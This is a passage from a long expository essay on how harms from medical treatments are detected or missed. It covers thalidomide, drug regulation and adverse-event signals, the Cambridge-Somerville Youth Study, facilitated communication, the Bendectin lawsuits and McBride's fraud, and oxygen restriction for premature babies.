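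Both observations had an explanation. The drug harmed limbs only during about two weeks of early pregnancy, and some women had unknowingly taken it in mixed remedies that did not name it. Warkany was convinced when the epidemic ended after the drug's withdrawal.

### Why a few doctors could see it

Limb defects of this kind were distinctive. In Krefeld, a pediatrician named Wiedemann saw four cases in the ten years from 1950 to 1959, then 13 in ten months.

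Most doctors could not have linked the birth defects to thalidomide from their own patients alone. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found that 0.17 percent of newborns in Hamburg were affected. A doctor there who delivered 200 babies a year would have seen one case about every three years. McBride saw three in five weeks because he had a very large practice and gave the drug to many of his patients. Lenz had to collect cases from other doctors.

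The type of defect also had to be recorded. Lenz and Knapp found that other malformations had not become more common. McBride put the usual rate of all congenital abnormalities at about 1.5 percent, so an official who counted only the total would have seen it rise only to about 1.7 percent.

Doctors can notice a distinctive harm much more easily than an increase in a common one. Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 50 pregnant women in a year. One version of the drug causes two cases of a limb defect that normally affects one baby in 100,000. Another version raises the risk of miscarriage from 15 to 19 percent, which also harms two more families.

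| Outcome among 50 women | Expected without the drug | Expected with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Rare limb defect | 0.0005 | 2 |
| Miscarriage | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Without the drug, the doctor would expect to see one limb defect every 2,000 years at that rate, so two in one year would be extremely unlikely. But ten or more miscarriages would happen by chance in about one year in five. Researchers would need a trial with about 1,400 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase in miscarriages.

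Thalidomide seems to have done both kinds of harm. Kelsey writes that nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths it caused. Nurses at McBride's hospital noticed a surge of miscarriages among his patients, but the losses stood out because many of the fetuses were oddly malformed.

Seeing cases of harm was not enough to lead to action. Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician in Cincinnati, gave thalidomide to pregnant women for the drug company Merrell and delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had malformations typical of the drug, according to Ruthenberg. He passed his results to the company by telephone, over lunch or during golf. A Merrell executive then wrote a paper, published under Nulsen's name, that called the drug safe in late pregnancy.

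False information misled a more careful investigator, the German pediatrician Weicker. In August 1961 he had details of 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned Contergan (thalidomide). He dismissed the connection because he had been told that Americans used the drug widely and had no such epidemic. His reasoning was sound, but thalidomide was not on sale in the United States. When he wrote to American medical centers, only one reported any cases, and it was in Cincinnati, where Merrell had its headquarters.

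### Withdrawal was uneven

More than 900 newly affected children were registered in Germany in 1962. Many of their mothers must already have been pregnant when sales stopped. Swedish newspapers reported the withdrawal under the German brand name, so doctors and patients in Sweden did not realize that their own products contained the same drug. Canada kept thalidomide on sale until March 1962, according to *The revival of thalidomide* (2011).

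Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but companies could still give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to an estimated 20,000 patients. The FDA knew of only 30 or 40 of these doctors. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to those doctors, and the rest did not hear from the company until the following spring. The FDA eventually traced about 17 affected children in the United States, and in roughly half the cases the drug had come from abroad.

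### New rules for selling drugs

Congress had been arguing over a stronger drug law for several years when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments within months. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it before sale. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency missed its deadline.

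The requirement to prove effectiveness was aimed at useless drugs, such as DES for miscarriage. It would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since thalidomide did help people sleep. The rules on testing responded more directly to what Merrell had done. Companies had to give the FDA safety data before testing a drug on people, identify the doctors involved and report alarming side effects at once. Doctors generally had to get patients' consent, which many of those who handed out thalidomide had not done.

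Britain had no comparable system. In May 1963 the politician Kenneth Robinson told Parliament that "any drug manufacturer could market any product however inadequately tested". The next month the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs to review drugs before sale and watch for harm afterward. New guidelines called for tests in pregnant rabbits and in either rats or mice. Botting thinks such tests would certainly have exposed thalidomide. The rabbit tests probably would have, since Somers produced limb defects in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal. Mice are less sensitive, and several early experiments in other animals found nothing, in some cases because the drug had broken down in solution before the animals received it.

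In 1964 the committee introduced the Yellow Card scheme, which gave doctors and dentists cards for reporting any suspected reaction to a drug. They did not have to prove that the drug was the cause. A doctor like Voss could now write to a body that sold no drugs and could compare his report with others. In 1968 ten countries began to pool their reports through the World Health Organization. This addressed another problem, the slow spread of warnings between countries. In the thalidomide years, British packages had carried a warning about nerve damage for about five months before the FDA learned of the risk.

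*Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored* (Anderson, 2016) examines claims that Britain could have acted much earlier to prevent the thalidomide disaster. In 1998 the clinical pharmacologist Routledge argued that *The Lancet*'s 1893 survey of deaths under anesthesia could have grown into a general reporting system. Others pointed to a 1904 warning about drugs in pregnancy and a 1914 proposal for a drug regulator. Anderson concludes that acting on all three would probably not have prevented the disaster entirely. A reporting system can detect a harmful drug only after it has injured someone, and thalidomide's injuries became visible only months after the mother took the tablet.

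### From a report to a signal

A single adverse event report is weak evidence, because people fall ill for many reasons while taking medicines. A signal is a pattern of reports that gives investigators reason to look further. One common method compares the share of a drug's reports that describe a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about a new sedative (2 percent) describe liver failure, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (0.5 percent). The ratio is 4. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios*, proposed treating a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are three or more cases and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

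Reviewers then check each report to see whether the illness began after the patient started the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. If they still suspect the drug, researchers usually need a study with a control group to measure the risk.

The ratio does not measure risk, because the database does not show how many people took the drug. Twenty cases of liver failure would be alarming among 10,000 users but might be fewer than expected among 10 million. Publicity can also sharply increase reports about one drug without any change in how often it causes harm.

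Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 20 reports would represent about 330 cases. But investigators cannot simply scale up the number of reports this way, because doctors are more likely to report some reactions than others.

Doctors also have to suspect the drug before they can report it. British doctors prescribed practolol, a heart drug, from 1970. It scarred some patients' eyes, but sore, dry eyes are common, and most reports arrived only after an eye specialist published a series of cases in 1975. The scheme would have been even less useful for detecting the deaths caused by encainide and flecainide, because deaths were already common among the patients who took them.

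### Can caution cost more lives than it saves?

Merrell argued that delay was dangerous. In April 1961 it compared thalidomide with barbiturates, which people used to kill themselves. Kelsey accepted that there was "a grain of truth" in this, since many people who take an overdose hope to be found in time. But she did not think the argument outweighed what was still unknown about the drug.

The general objection to approval rules is that a regulator who approves a bad drug can be confronted with its victims, while people who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. They die of ordinary diseases, so the deaths caused by delay are hard to tell apart from other deaths that are already common.

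The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Peltzman concluded that consumers lost more from this decline than they gained from being spared useless drugs. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, and that a count of new drugs does not show how many were useful. When the FDA reviewed drugs approved on safety grounds alone between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

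Beta-blockers provided evidence both for and against the FDA's caution. The FDA did not approve one for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun using them for it. Some American patients probably had strokes that earlier treatment would have prevented. But the FDA's caution also spared Americans the injuries that practolol, a beta-blocker, caused in Britain.

Better evidence comes from a change in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to review applications faster. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The fees came with review deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA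 approved just before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

On these figures, faster review did more good than harm overall, although rushing individual decisions was risky. This supports employing enough reviewers, but it is much weaker evidence for dropping the requirement to prove that a drug works, because the 1992 law kept that requirement.

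## What if the people being helped say that it worked?

People file an adverse event report when they suspect that a treatment did harm. If both the helpers and the people they help are pleased, nobody files one. This happened with a counseling program for boys in Massachusetts and a method of typing for people who cannot speak. Researchers found the problem with the counseling program by using a control group, and the problem with the typing method by using a form of blinding.

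### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, set out to test whether friendship could keep boys out of crime. Each boy in the program would get steady support and guidance from an adult outside his family. The staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville. They took average boys as well as difficult ones, so that joining the program would not mark a boy as a future delinquent.

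Psychologists sorted 650 of the boys into pairs after comparing them on 142 characteristics. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*). The counselors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, referred them to doctors and advised their parents. The control group got no special services. In 1942, wartime shortages led the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs, or 506 boys. The program closed in 1945.

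The first evaluation, published in 1951, found no overall difference in how well the two groups had adjusted. Gottfredson (2010) writes in *Deviancy training* that the people involved still thought benefits would probably appear as the boys matured. A 1956 assessment also found no effect on crime.

The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in 1975 and 1976, about 30 years after the program ended. Her team searched court, hospital and death records and sent out questionnaires. Two-thirds of the treated men who replied said the program had helped them, in some cases by keeping them out of trouble, but the comparison with the control group did not support their view.

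| Outcome at the 30-year follow-up | Treated men | Control men |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of a crime | Same number | Same number |
| At least two crimes, among men with a record | 78% | 67% |
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Had received treatment for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Had been in a mental hospital for another illness | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| White-collar or professional job, among men who replied | 29% | 43% |

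Among the men who had died, the treated men had died an average of six years younger than the controls. Among those in mental hospitals, the treated men had more serious diagnoses. On the questionnaires, treated men reported more alcoholism and more stress-related illness. The two groups were alike in general life satisfaction, use of leisure time and political views.

### Did the counseling do harm?

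The treated boys did worse on every outcome where McCord found a significant difference. She compared the two groups on many outcomes, so chance alone would produce a few significant differences, but about half of those should have favored the treated boys. Either the program did some harm or the treated boys had started at a disadvantage.

There is good reason to suspect that the treated group was at a disadvantage. When the staff reduced the size of the study, they chose which treated boys to drop, and each boy's matched control was dropped with him. Gottfredson notes that they dropped only boys with "relatively few needs" and kept all the difficult ones. Suppose the program had no effect, and 100 of the 325 boys in each group would get into serious trouble. The staff drop 65 treated boys who would all stay out of trouble, along with their 65 controls, 20 of whom would get into trouble.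 That leaves 260 pairs, in which 100 treated boys (38 percent) and 80 controls (31 percent) get into trouble. This example exaggerates the bias, because no staff could predict so well and the boys in each pair resembled each other. Still, the remaining controls had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 background measures, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

Most of the family figures that Welsh and colleagues give suggest that the treated boys started at a disadvantage. Fathers were absent from 31 percent of treated boys' homes and 23 percent of controls' homes. Ten percent of the treated boys' fathers had white-collar or professional jobs, compared with 15 percent of the controls' fathers, so some of the later gap in the men's own jobs may reflect differences that existed before the program began. Unemployment, however, was more common among the controls' fathers.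 Fewer than half the men in each group returned the questionnaire, so their answers about jobs and drinking are weaker evidence than the official records.

Welsh and colleagues followed the men until the end of 2017, when 446 of the 506 were known to be dead. They found no statistically significant difference in mortality and concluded that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted. But their results do not rule out harm. At any given age, the treated men's death rate was 18 percent higher than the untreated men's, with a plausible range from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. In 36 pairs only one man had died, and in 23 of those pairs it was the treated man. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 13 percent of the time.

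The study is therefore better evidence that the counseling failed than that it did harm. Dropping boys could have biased McCord's results enough to hide a small benefit. But the 1951 evaluation had also checked police and court records for all 325 original pairs, which avoided this bias, and found the treated boys slightly worse off.

### The summer camps

McCord first proposed four ways in which the program might have caused harm. The counselors' values might have clashed with those of the boys' families. The boys might have come to depend on help that then stopped, or to see themselves as people who needed help. The program might also have raised hopes that were later disappointed. She looked for signs of each in the questionnaires and found some support only for the last, because treated men were more often dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

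Later McCord and the psychologist Thomas Dishion suggested another cause. The program had sent nearly half of the treated boys to summer camps, where they could spend hours impressing each other with stories of breaking rules. She and Dishion found that bad outcomes were ten times as common among boys sent to camp more than once as among their matched controls. Boys sent only once showed no such difference.

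Boys were not randomly assigned to camp, so counselors might have sent those who were already getting into trouble. No one recorded what the boys talked about there, either. Gottfredson's own research on after-school programs provides more direct evidence of such influence. Her team saw children reward each other's talk of misbehavior, especially during loosely organized activities, and found that more adult supervision did not cancel the effect. Even the most effective group leaders sometimes responded approvingly to such talk during lessons meant to prevent misbehavior.

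If the camps did cause the harm, a man who remembered camp fondly 30 years later may really have enjoyed it, even though it was bad for him.

### What the men could know

A treated man knew whether his counselor had been kind and whether he had looked forward to the visits, but he could not know whether the program had kept him out of trouble, because he could not compare his life with how it would have gone without the program.

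The grateful men may also have been unusual. About 75 of the 113 treated men who replied said the program had helped them. That is only 30 percent of the 253 men in the program, and those who disliked it had less reason to reply. Still, any one of the grateful men could have been right, because an average doesn't show how the program affected each person. Helen Witmer, who did the first evaluation, thought it had helped boys who already had other support and harmed some of the most troubled ones. McCord found no sign that the effect depended on how likely a boy had seemed to become delinquent, but the program could still have helped some boys and harmed others in ways that neither she nor Witmer measured.

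Providers' approval can be partly right too. In the early 1980s a school program called PATHE, in Charleston, South Carolina, combined changes to whole schools with counseling and tutoring for at-risk students. Between 80 and 100 percent of teachers at each school said that it improved achievement, and between 62 and 94 percent said that it improved discipline. Gottfredson randomly assigned 1,161 students to receive the individual help or not. Among twelfth graders, 76 percent of those who got help graduated, compared with 42 percent of the others. But the students who got help also reported more drug use, and measures of problem behavior were higher for them in six of the seven schools. The teachers' answers were reasonable, because they were judging the whole program, which seems to have improved behavior in the high schools generally. But they had no way to see that the individual counseling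 might be working against that improvement.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard or board. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw the method in Australia and brought it to the United States around 1990. He believed that many autistic people had normal intelligence but could not control their bodies well enough to speak or type alone.

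The results astonished people who had worked with these clients for years. Frontline's 1993 television documentary *Prisoners of Silence* interviewed staff at the O.D. Heck Center, a state institution in Schenectady, New York. Marian Pitsas, a speech pathologist, learned the method at Syracuse with two colleagues and helped teach it to all three shifts. Jimmy Maruska, another staff member, recalled that people the staff had treated as low-functioning suddenly "were right up there with us". Ray Paglieri, who directed the autism program, thought they were about to redefine autism.

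Others wondered who was doing the typing. Howard Shane of Boston Children's Hospital fitted disabled people with devices they could work by moving an eyebrow or puffing on a straw. He asked why autistic people needed someone to hold their hands when many of them could move their hands themselves. Critics also noticed that children of five and six were producing perfectly spelled sentences. Biklen replied that children pick up reading from the words around them, in preschool classrooms and on *Sesame Street*, though he admitted there was something unusual about it.

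The question had serious consequences because some of the typed messages accused people of crimes. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Prisoners’ Puts Autism Technique to Test* mentions Matt Gerardi, an autistic person who had supposedly typed charges of sexual abuse. If the helper had written such a message, an innocent person might be prosecuted over an accusation the supposed accuser had never made.

### Different pictures

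The O.D. Heck staff agreed to a test because they expected to pass it. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, published on the Facilitated Communication website, which is run by critics of the method, describes the study in detail. Paglieri and three other researchers chose the 12 best typists in the program, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. Nine helpers took part, all firm believers. They told the typists that the main purpose was to show others that the method was real, and all 12 typed that they were willing.

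A screen kept the typist and the helper from seeing each other's pictures. The researchers showed the typist a picture of a familiar object and asked for its name. In some trials the helper saw no picture, and in others the typist worked without being touched. In the rest, both saw pictures, sometimes the same and sometimes different. The helpers could encourage the typists, and everyone took breaks when a typist seemed tired or upset.

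The trials with different pictures are especially informative. If the typist sees a key and the helper sees a cup, a typist who is choosing the letters should type "key". A typist who is nervous or cannot find the word should type something wrong or nothing, but only the helper has a reason to produce "cup".

In 180 trials, judges who did not know the method found no clear correct response to the typist's picture. When the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only correct names were for the helper's, according to the study's summary in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The researchers concluded that the helpers were unknowingly deciding what the typists wrote.

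The same page summarizes a 1993 test by Eberlin and colleagues of 21 autistic people. The researchers gave them 20 hours of training, during which some helpers reported seeing new abilities in them. When the researchers kept the helpers from seeing or hearing the questions, none of the 21 showed unexpected ability to read or write.

### How helpers could write without knowing it

People make small movements without intending or noticing them, which psychologists call the ideomotor effect. It explains how the pointer on a Ouija board can spell words when nobody is deliberately pushing it. A helper who holds someone's hand over a keyboard expects a certain letter and may press or relax slightly as the hand passes over that key. Each letter makes the next one easier to guess, so after a T and an H the helper probably expects an E. The helper feels the hand moving toward the right key and believes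 that the typist is leading.

Sincerity doesn't protect against this, and conviction may make it worse. According to the critics' website, an article by the psychologist Daniel Wegner shows that helpers who believe the method can work are more likely to make it appear to work.

The typed words also seemed to confirm the method. Biklen said that once a person began to communicate, you could ask, "What's going on here?" To explain why autistic people needed a hand to hold, he quoted someone who had typed that it "helps me by slowing me down". But if helpers were writing the messages, that testimony came from a helper and wasn't independent evidence that the method worked. The 12 typists' agreement to take part in the O.D. Heck study could have come from helpers too, which is one reason the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

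### Supporters' replies

Supporters say that autistic people have trouble finding words, particularly under pressure, so a picture-naming test is unfair. This could explain why a typist failed to name a picture, but not why the typist named one that only the helper could see. The researchers also recorded spontaneous messages that clients typed between tasks with the helpers' support. Supporters have also blamed poorly trained helpers, but the O.D. Heck staff had learned the method from Syracuse or from colleagues trained there, and had thought their clients were doing very well.

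In the Frontline documentary, Biklen said that "it almost doesn't matter how many instances of failed studies we have" (quoted in Facilitated Communication's *Response to Reader Question*). Failed tests of some typists do not prove that every typist would fail, and one clear success would show that the method can work for somebody. But if failed tests never count as evidence, no result could show that a helper is speaking for someone who cannot object.

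Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi write that facilitated communication was generally discredited by the mid-1990s. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry took a position against it in 1993, as did the American Psychological Association in 1994. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) strengthened its position in 2018. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* says that nobody should use the method, and lists false accusations, wasted money and delayed access to effective help among its harms. ASHA's position does not apply to people who type without a helper's influence.

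### Why the belief survived

Parents had strong reasons to hope that the technique worked. "Emotionally, as parents, you want more than anything to believe," one father told Education Week (1994), although he had decided that it was a sham. Giving it up meant losing what seemed to be their child's own voice, including anything loving the child had typed. Doctors could replace insulin comas with chlorpromazine without ever admitting that they had been wrong, but families had no comparable replacement. A device that a child could work alone might produce only a few simple requests, whereas the technique had produced poems.

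Related methods appeared that did not require holding the typist's hand. In the Rapid Prompting Method, an instructor uses spoken, visual or touch prompts to get a person to point to letters. Spelling to Communicate uses spoken and gestural prompts to coach the person's movements. The O.D. Heck results do not show who writes the messages in these methods, since the physical contact is different. But a helper who holds the board, gives prompts or decides which letters count can still influence the message.

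*Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, a statement by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), cites considerable evidence that helpers write the messages in facilitated communication. For rapid prompting, it cites a lack of evidence that the method works and similar concerns about authorship. The association adopted the statement in 2019 and again in May 2026, and supports neither method. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* also advises against rapid prompting, and the National Autism Center has found no established evidence that Spelling to Communicate is effective.

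These methods still had active supporters in 2026. *MAHA’s treatments for autism* (Allen, 2026) describes Elizabeth Bonker's campaign to have government agencies pay for training in assisted spelling. Bonker, 28, cannot speak and typed her answers to the reporter while her mother held the keyboard. Facilitated Communication's *The Uniquely Human Podcast discusses FC promotion at Autism Spectrum News* counted 27 favorable articles in one issue of *Autism Spectrum News*.

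The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which had objected to ASHA's proposed positions in 2018, published *Why Wouldn’t You Try It?* in September 2026. The essay, under Gregory Tino's name, describes 24 years of silence and says that Spelling to Communicate saved his life and that he is fluent with three partners (two practitioners and his mother). This is weak evidence that the words are his. If one partner's habits were producing them, the method might fail with the others, but all three partners could be influencing him in the same way. A better test would be to tell him something while his partner is out of the room and then ask him to spell it.

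### What satisfaction can show

People are usually the best judges of whether they feel comforted, respected or less alone. The Cambridge-Somerville men could report that a counselor had been good to them, and court records could not show they were wrong. Comfort is worth having even if it changes nothing else. A nonspeaking person might also benefit when teachers start talking to them as an intelligent adult, even if someone else is choosing the letters.

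People's satisfaction with help doesn't show what would have happened without it, or reveal effects they have no way to notice. Users' approval of AI systems is limited as evidence in the same way as a survey of counseled boys. With facilitated communication, researchers first have to find out whether the words expressing satisfaction came from the typist, because parents and helpers can speak only for their own relief.

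Being too quick to doubt recipients can also do harm. One mother's suspicion of DES helped Boston doctors find the cause of her daughter's cancer. People who cannot speak are especially easy to dismiss, because others may take silence for a lack of understanding. Shane's patients with cerebral palsy could say a great deal once they had equipment they controlled themselves.

A blinded test can protect such people whether they pass or fail. Someone who passes has strong evidence to show a school or a court that the words are their own. A failure shows that the messages tested were unreliable, not that the person has nothing to say, and it is a reason to look for a way of communicating that does not depend on a helper.

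## When were the critics, or the corrections, wrong?

Historians remember Widukind Lenz because he was right that thalidomide injured babies. If the drug had been harmless, he would be an obscure pediatrician. Famous cases of medical dissent therefore cannot show how often dissenters are right. Suppose 1,000 doctors each warn against a different remedy and 20 of them are right. If all 20 become famous, along with one who was spectacularly wrong, anyone who reads the histories will find that 20 of 21 critics were right, when the true share was 2 percent. Nobody seems to have counted all the warnings doctors have raised, so the real share is unknown.

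Critics who are right can also be forgotten. In 1957 a doctor named Gordon published a letter about a serious gap in the trial that had ended routine oxygen for premature babies. Three years later, researchers published figures directly relevant to Gordon's point but did not mention the letter, according to Silverman's book, which is on the website Neonatology on the Web.

### The lawsuits over Bendectin

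Merrell, the company that had tried to sell thalidomide in the United States, also made Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy known elsewhere as Debendox. It contained an antihistamine, vitamin B6 and, until 1976, an antispasmodic drug that turned out not to help. Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues (2014), in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*, report that as many as a quarter of pregnant American women took Bendectin at its peak.

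In the late 1960s doctors began writing to medical journals about babies with birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin. After thalidomide and DES, the worry was reasonable. But so many women took the pill that thousands would have had affected children even if it was harmless. Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, estimates that it was used in about 30 million pregnancies. Without any effect from the drug, about 10,000 of those babies would have had limb defects and 240,000 would have had heart defects.

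The first major lawsuit over Bendectin, brought by the Mekdeci family, came to trial in Florida in January 1980. *New Morning Sickness Drug Diclegis Has Troubled History*, a law firm's article, reports that the jury awarded the family $20,000 for medical expenses. The judge threw out the verdict, and a second jury sided with the company. Law firms ran publicity campaigns claiming that the drug caused birth defects, and by 1983 more than 300 suits were pending.

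The FDA's advisory committee had reviewed 13 studies in September 1980. Eleven found no link with birth defects, and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data did not show an association. It still advised the FDA to limit the drug to women whom simpler measures had not helped, include a patient leaflet and encourage more studies.

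The company, by then called Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin worldwide on June 9, 1983. It blamed bad publicity and the burden of the lawsuits. Its insurance premiums had reached $10 million a year, while the drug brought in only $13 million.

By 1994 the company had won 30 of the 32 American cases that had gone through the courts, and the other two were on appeal (Milliken, 1994, *'Thalidomide' doctor alleges plot to gag him*). Sanders (1993) read the transcripts of six trials to find out why some juries had disagreed with most scientists, and concluded that a trial cannot adequately convey the weight of scientific opinion to a jury.

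### What the studies found

*Bendectin and birth defects* (McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, 1994) pooled 27 studies. Babies exposed to Bendectin in the first three months of pregnancy had 0.95 times the usual risk of a malformation, with a plausible range from 0.88 to 1.04. An overall figure can mask an increase in one rare defect, as it nearly would have with thalidomide, so the researchers also looked at defects separately. The relative risk was 0.81 for cleft lip and palate and 1.11 for limb defects, and chance could explain both differences. Even if the limb figure were a real effect, it would mean about one extra case in 27,000 exposed pregnancies. The evidence is thinner for rarer defects. One study of diaphragmatic hernia, a hole in the muscle below the lungs, was compatible with anything from a 19 percent reduction in risk to nearly a fourfold increase.

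Individual studies did produce alarming results. Shiono and Klebanoff followed 31,564 newborns in California and found no overall increase in major malformations among those exposed to Bendectin, but three of the 58 kinds they examined were significantly more common. Chance should produce about three such results in 58 comparisons. A lawyer who cited only those three could have made the study look like strong evidence against the drug.

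If a quarter of pregnant women took Bendectin and it doubled the risk of birth defects, the national rate should have fallen by a fifth after the drug's withdrawal in 1983. But the rate in 1985–87 was the same as in 1978–80.

Hospital stays for vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 per 1,000 in 1981–87. The withdrawal of Bendectin probably contributed, but it may not explain the whole rise. The drug was still on sale for the first two years of the later period, and hospitals may have changed their admission practices for other reasons. Slaughter and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports that some women who had taken the drug ended their pregnancies out of fear.

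The FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) cleared the way for other companies to sell copies. None reached American pharmacies until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination as Diclegis after a randomized, placebo-controlled trial. Scientific American's *New Study Raises Concerns About Morning Sickness Drug* later reported missing data and high dropout rates in an early trial of the drug. Those problems are a reason to ask how well the drug works, which is a separate question from whether it causes birth defects.

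### McBride's rabbits

William McBride's warning about thalidomide had made him a national hero in Australia. He used some of the award money to found a research institute, Foundation 41, and he testified against Merrell Dow in several American trials. In 1982 he and two colleagues published an experiment in which hyoscine, a drug similar to an ingredient of Debendox, seemed to cause deformities when given to pregnant rabbits.

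*Dr 'did not see records'*, a newspaper report of McBride's later testimony, describes how the paper came about. McBride had relied on a table from his assistant Philip Vardy and never asked to see the original records. An examiner for the journal pointed out that if the results were correct, two or three of the rabbits would have died. McBride then changed some of the results. A research assistant resigned after discovering altered figures. In his *Note on the Paper 'Effects of Scopolamine Hydrobromide'* (1983), McBride conceded that the rabbits had swallowed less of the drug than he had stated, but blamed the difficulty of measuring how much water they drank.

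A radio program accused him of fraud in 1987, and an inquiry set up by his own foundation reached the same conclusion the next year. In February 1993 a medical tribunal upheld four of seven allegations about his research and said he had been "deliberately selecting and culling data". He admitted altering the doses and publishing false material (Milliken, 1993, *'Thalidomide doctor' guilty of medical fraud*). The tribunal struck him off the medical register that July.

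McBride said drug companies had conspired against him. A retired Australian admiral confirmed that a private investigator had approached him in 1980 and said a drug company was paying for information about McBride. The company denied any part in a plot. Even if the company had spied on him, he had still changed the figures. He may have done so sincerely. He once said that drug companies had a vested interest in their products, and that he had "a vested interest in protecting unborn babies".

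The case shows how little a critic's past success can prove. McBride and Lenz had both been right about thalidomide, but Brent's list of expert witnesses, supplied by one of the company's law firms, shows McBride testifying for the families and Lenz for the company. A juror could not have chosen between them by their records on thalidomide. The fraud does not show that Bendectin was safe, and it did not start the alarm, because the first trial and the FDA's review both came before the paper.

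### How oxygen restriction went too far

The critics were right about the danger of oxygen, but the correction probably killed some of the babies it was meant to protect. The 1953–54 trial had allowed babies in the restricted-oxygen group up to 50 percent oxygen and enrolled babies no earlier than two days after birth, but many nurseries then limited oxygen to 40 percent from the first hour.

In March 1954, advisers to New York City's health department voted to keep babies' oxygen under 40 percent "unless respiratory embarrassment is present", meaning unless the baby was struggling to breathe. According to the notes to Silverman's book, on the website Neonatology on the Web, the version the department sent to hospitals lacked this exception, and nobody explained why.

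Fear of lawsuits reinforced the ceiling on oxygen. A blind child's family could sue over too much oxygen, but parents whose baby had died of lung disease would have struggled to show that more oxygen would have helped. In a 1980 account on Neonatology on the Web, the pediatrician Richard Day describes an award of $2.88 million to a man blinded as a baby in the trial's routine-oxygen group, although he had received the standard care of the time.

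Mary Ellen Avery and Ella Oppenheimer found the first sign of trouble at Johns Hopkins Hospital, more than five years after the trial. They compared premature babies from a period of generous oxygen with those from the years of restriction. They were studying hyaline membrane disease, a common cause of death in which immature lungs lack the substance that keeps them open.

| Babies weighing 1.0 to 2.5 kg at birth | 1944–48, generous oxygen | 1954–58, restricted oxygen |
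|---|---|---|
| Births | 1,152 | 1,492 |
| Deaths between 30 minutes and 6 days | 95 (8.2%) | 186 (12.5%) |
| Hyaline membrane disease at autopsy | 17 (1.5%) | 56 (3.8%) |

One pathologist reviewed all the slides, and doctors autopsied about three-quarters of the dead babies in both periods, so closer examination does not explain the increase. But the babies may have been smaller or sicker in the later years, and the lung disease accounts for only about half of the extra deaths. Avery and Oppenheimer suggested that some infants might need more oxygen than they were getting, but few specialists responded.

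In the early 1960s Alison McDonald, in London, published a follow-up of 1,081 children who had weighed 1.8 kilograms or less at birth. She examined them at ages six to eight. Among the 194 born before 31 weeks of pregnancy, those who had received oxygen for longer were more likely to have the eye disease but less likely to have spastic diplegia, a stiffness and weakness of the legs caused by brain damage. She found no such pattern for diplegia in children born at 31 weeks or later. Doctors tended to give more oxygen to sicker babies, which should have made oxygen look worse for the brain, so her result is harder to dismiss than most such comparisons. But it came from one subgroup, and hospitals that gave more oxygen may have differed in other ways.

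A new technique for measuring oxygen in small blood samples produced the evidence that changed practice. Doctors found that many babies with breathing trouble had too little oxygen in their blood while breathing 40 percent oxygen. Nurseries had been limiting the oxygen concentration in the incubator, but the amount reaching the baby's tissues was what mattered. They began to relax the limit in the mid-1960s.

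### Why the trial missed the early deaths

In the trial's hospitals, 634 babies in the eligible weight range died in their first 48 hours, before they could be enrolled. Another 166 died after enrolling, so about four in five deaths fell outside the trial. The planners knew this, but they were studying the eye disease, and babies who died so early could not help them study it.

Even after 48 hours, the comparison was weak. During the randomized stage, 15 of 68 babies on routine oxygen died (22 percent), compared with 36 of 144 on restricted oxygen (25 percent). Those figures are compatible with anything from restriction lowering the death rate by 9 percentage points to raising it by 15. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a recent review, gives the rates as 22 and 21 percent, but the 21 percent includes hundreds of babies who entered after random assignment ended.

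### Sixteen deaths for each sighted baby

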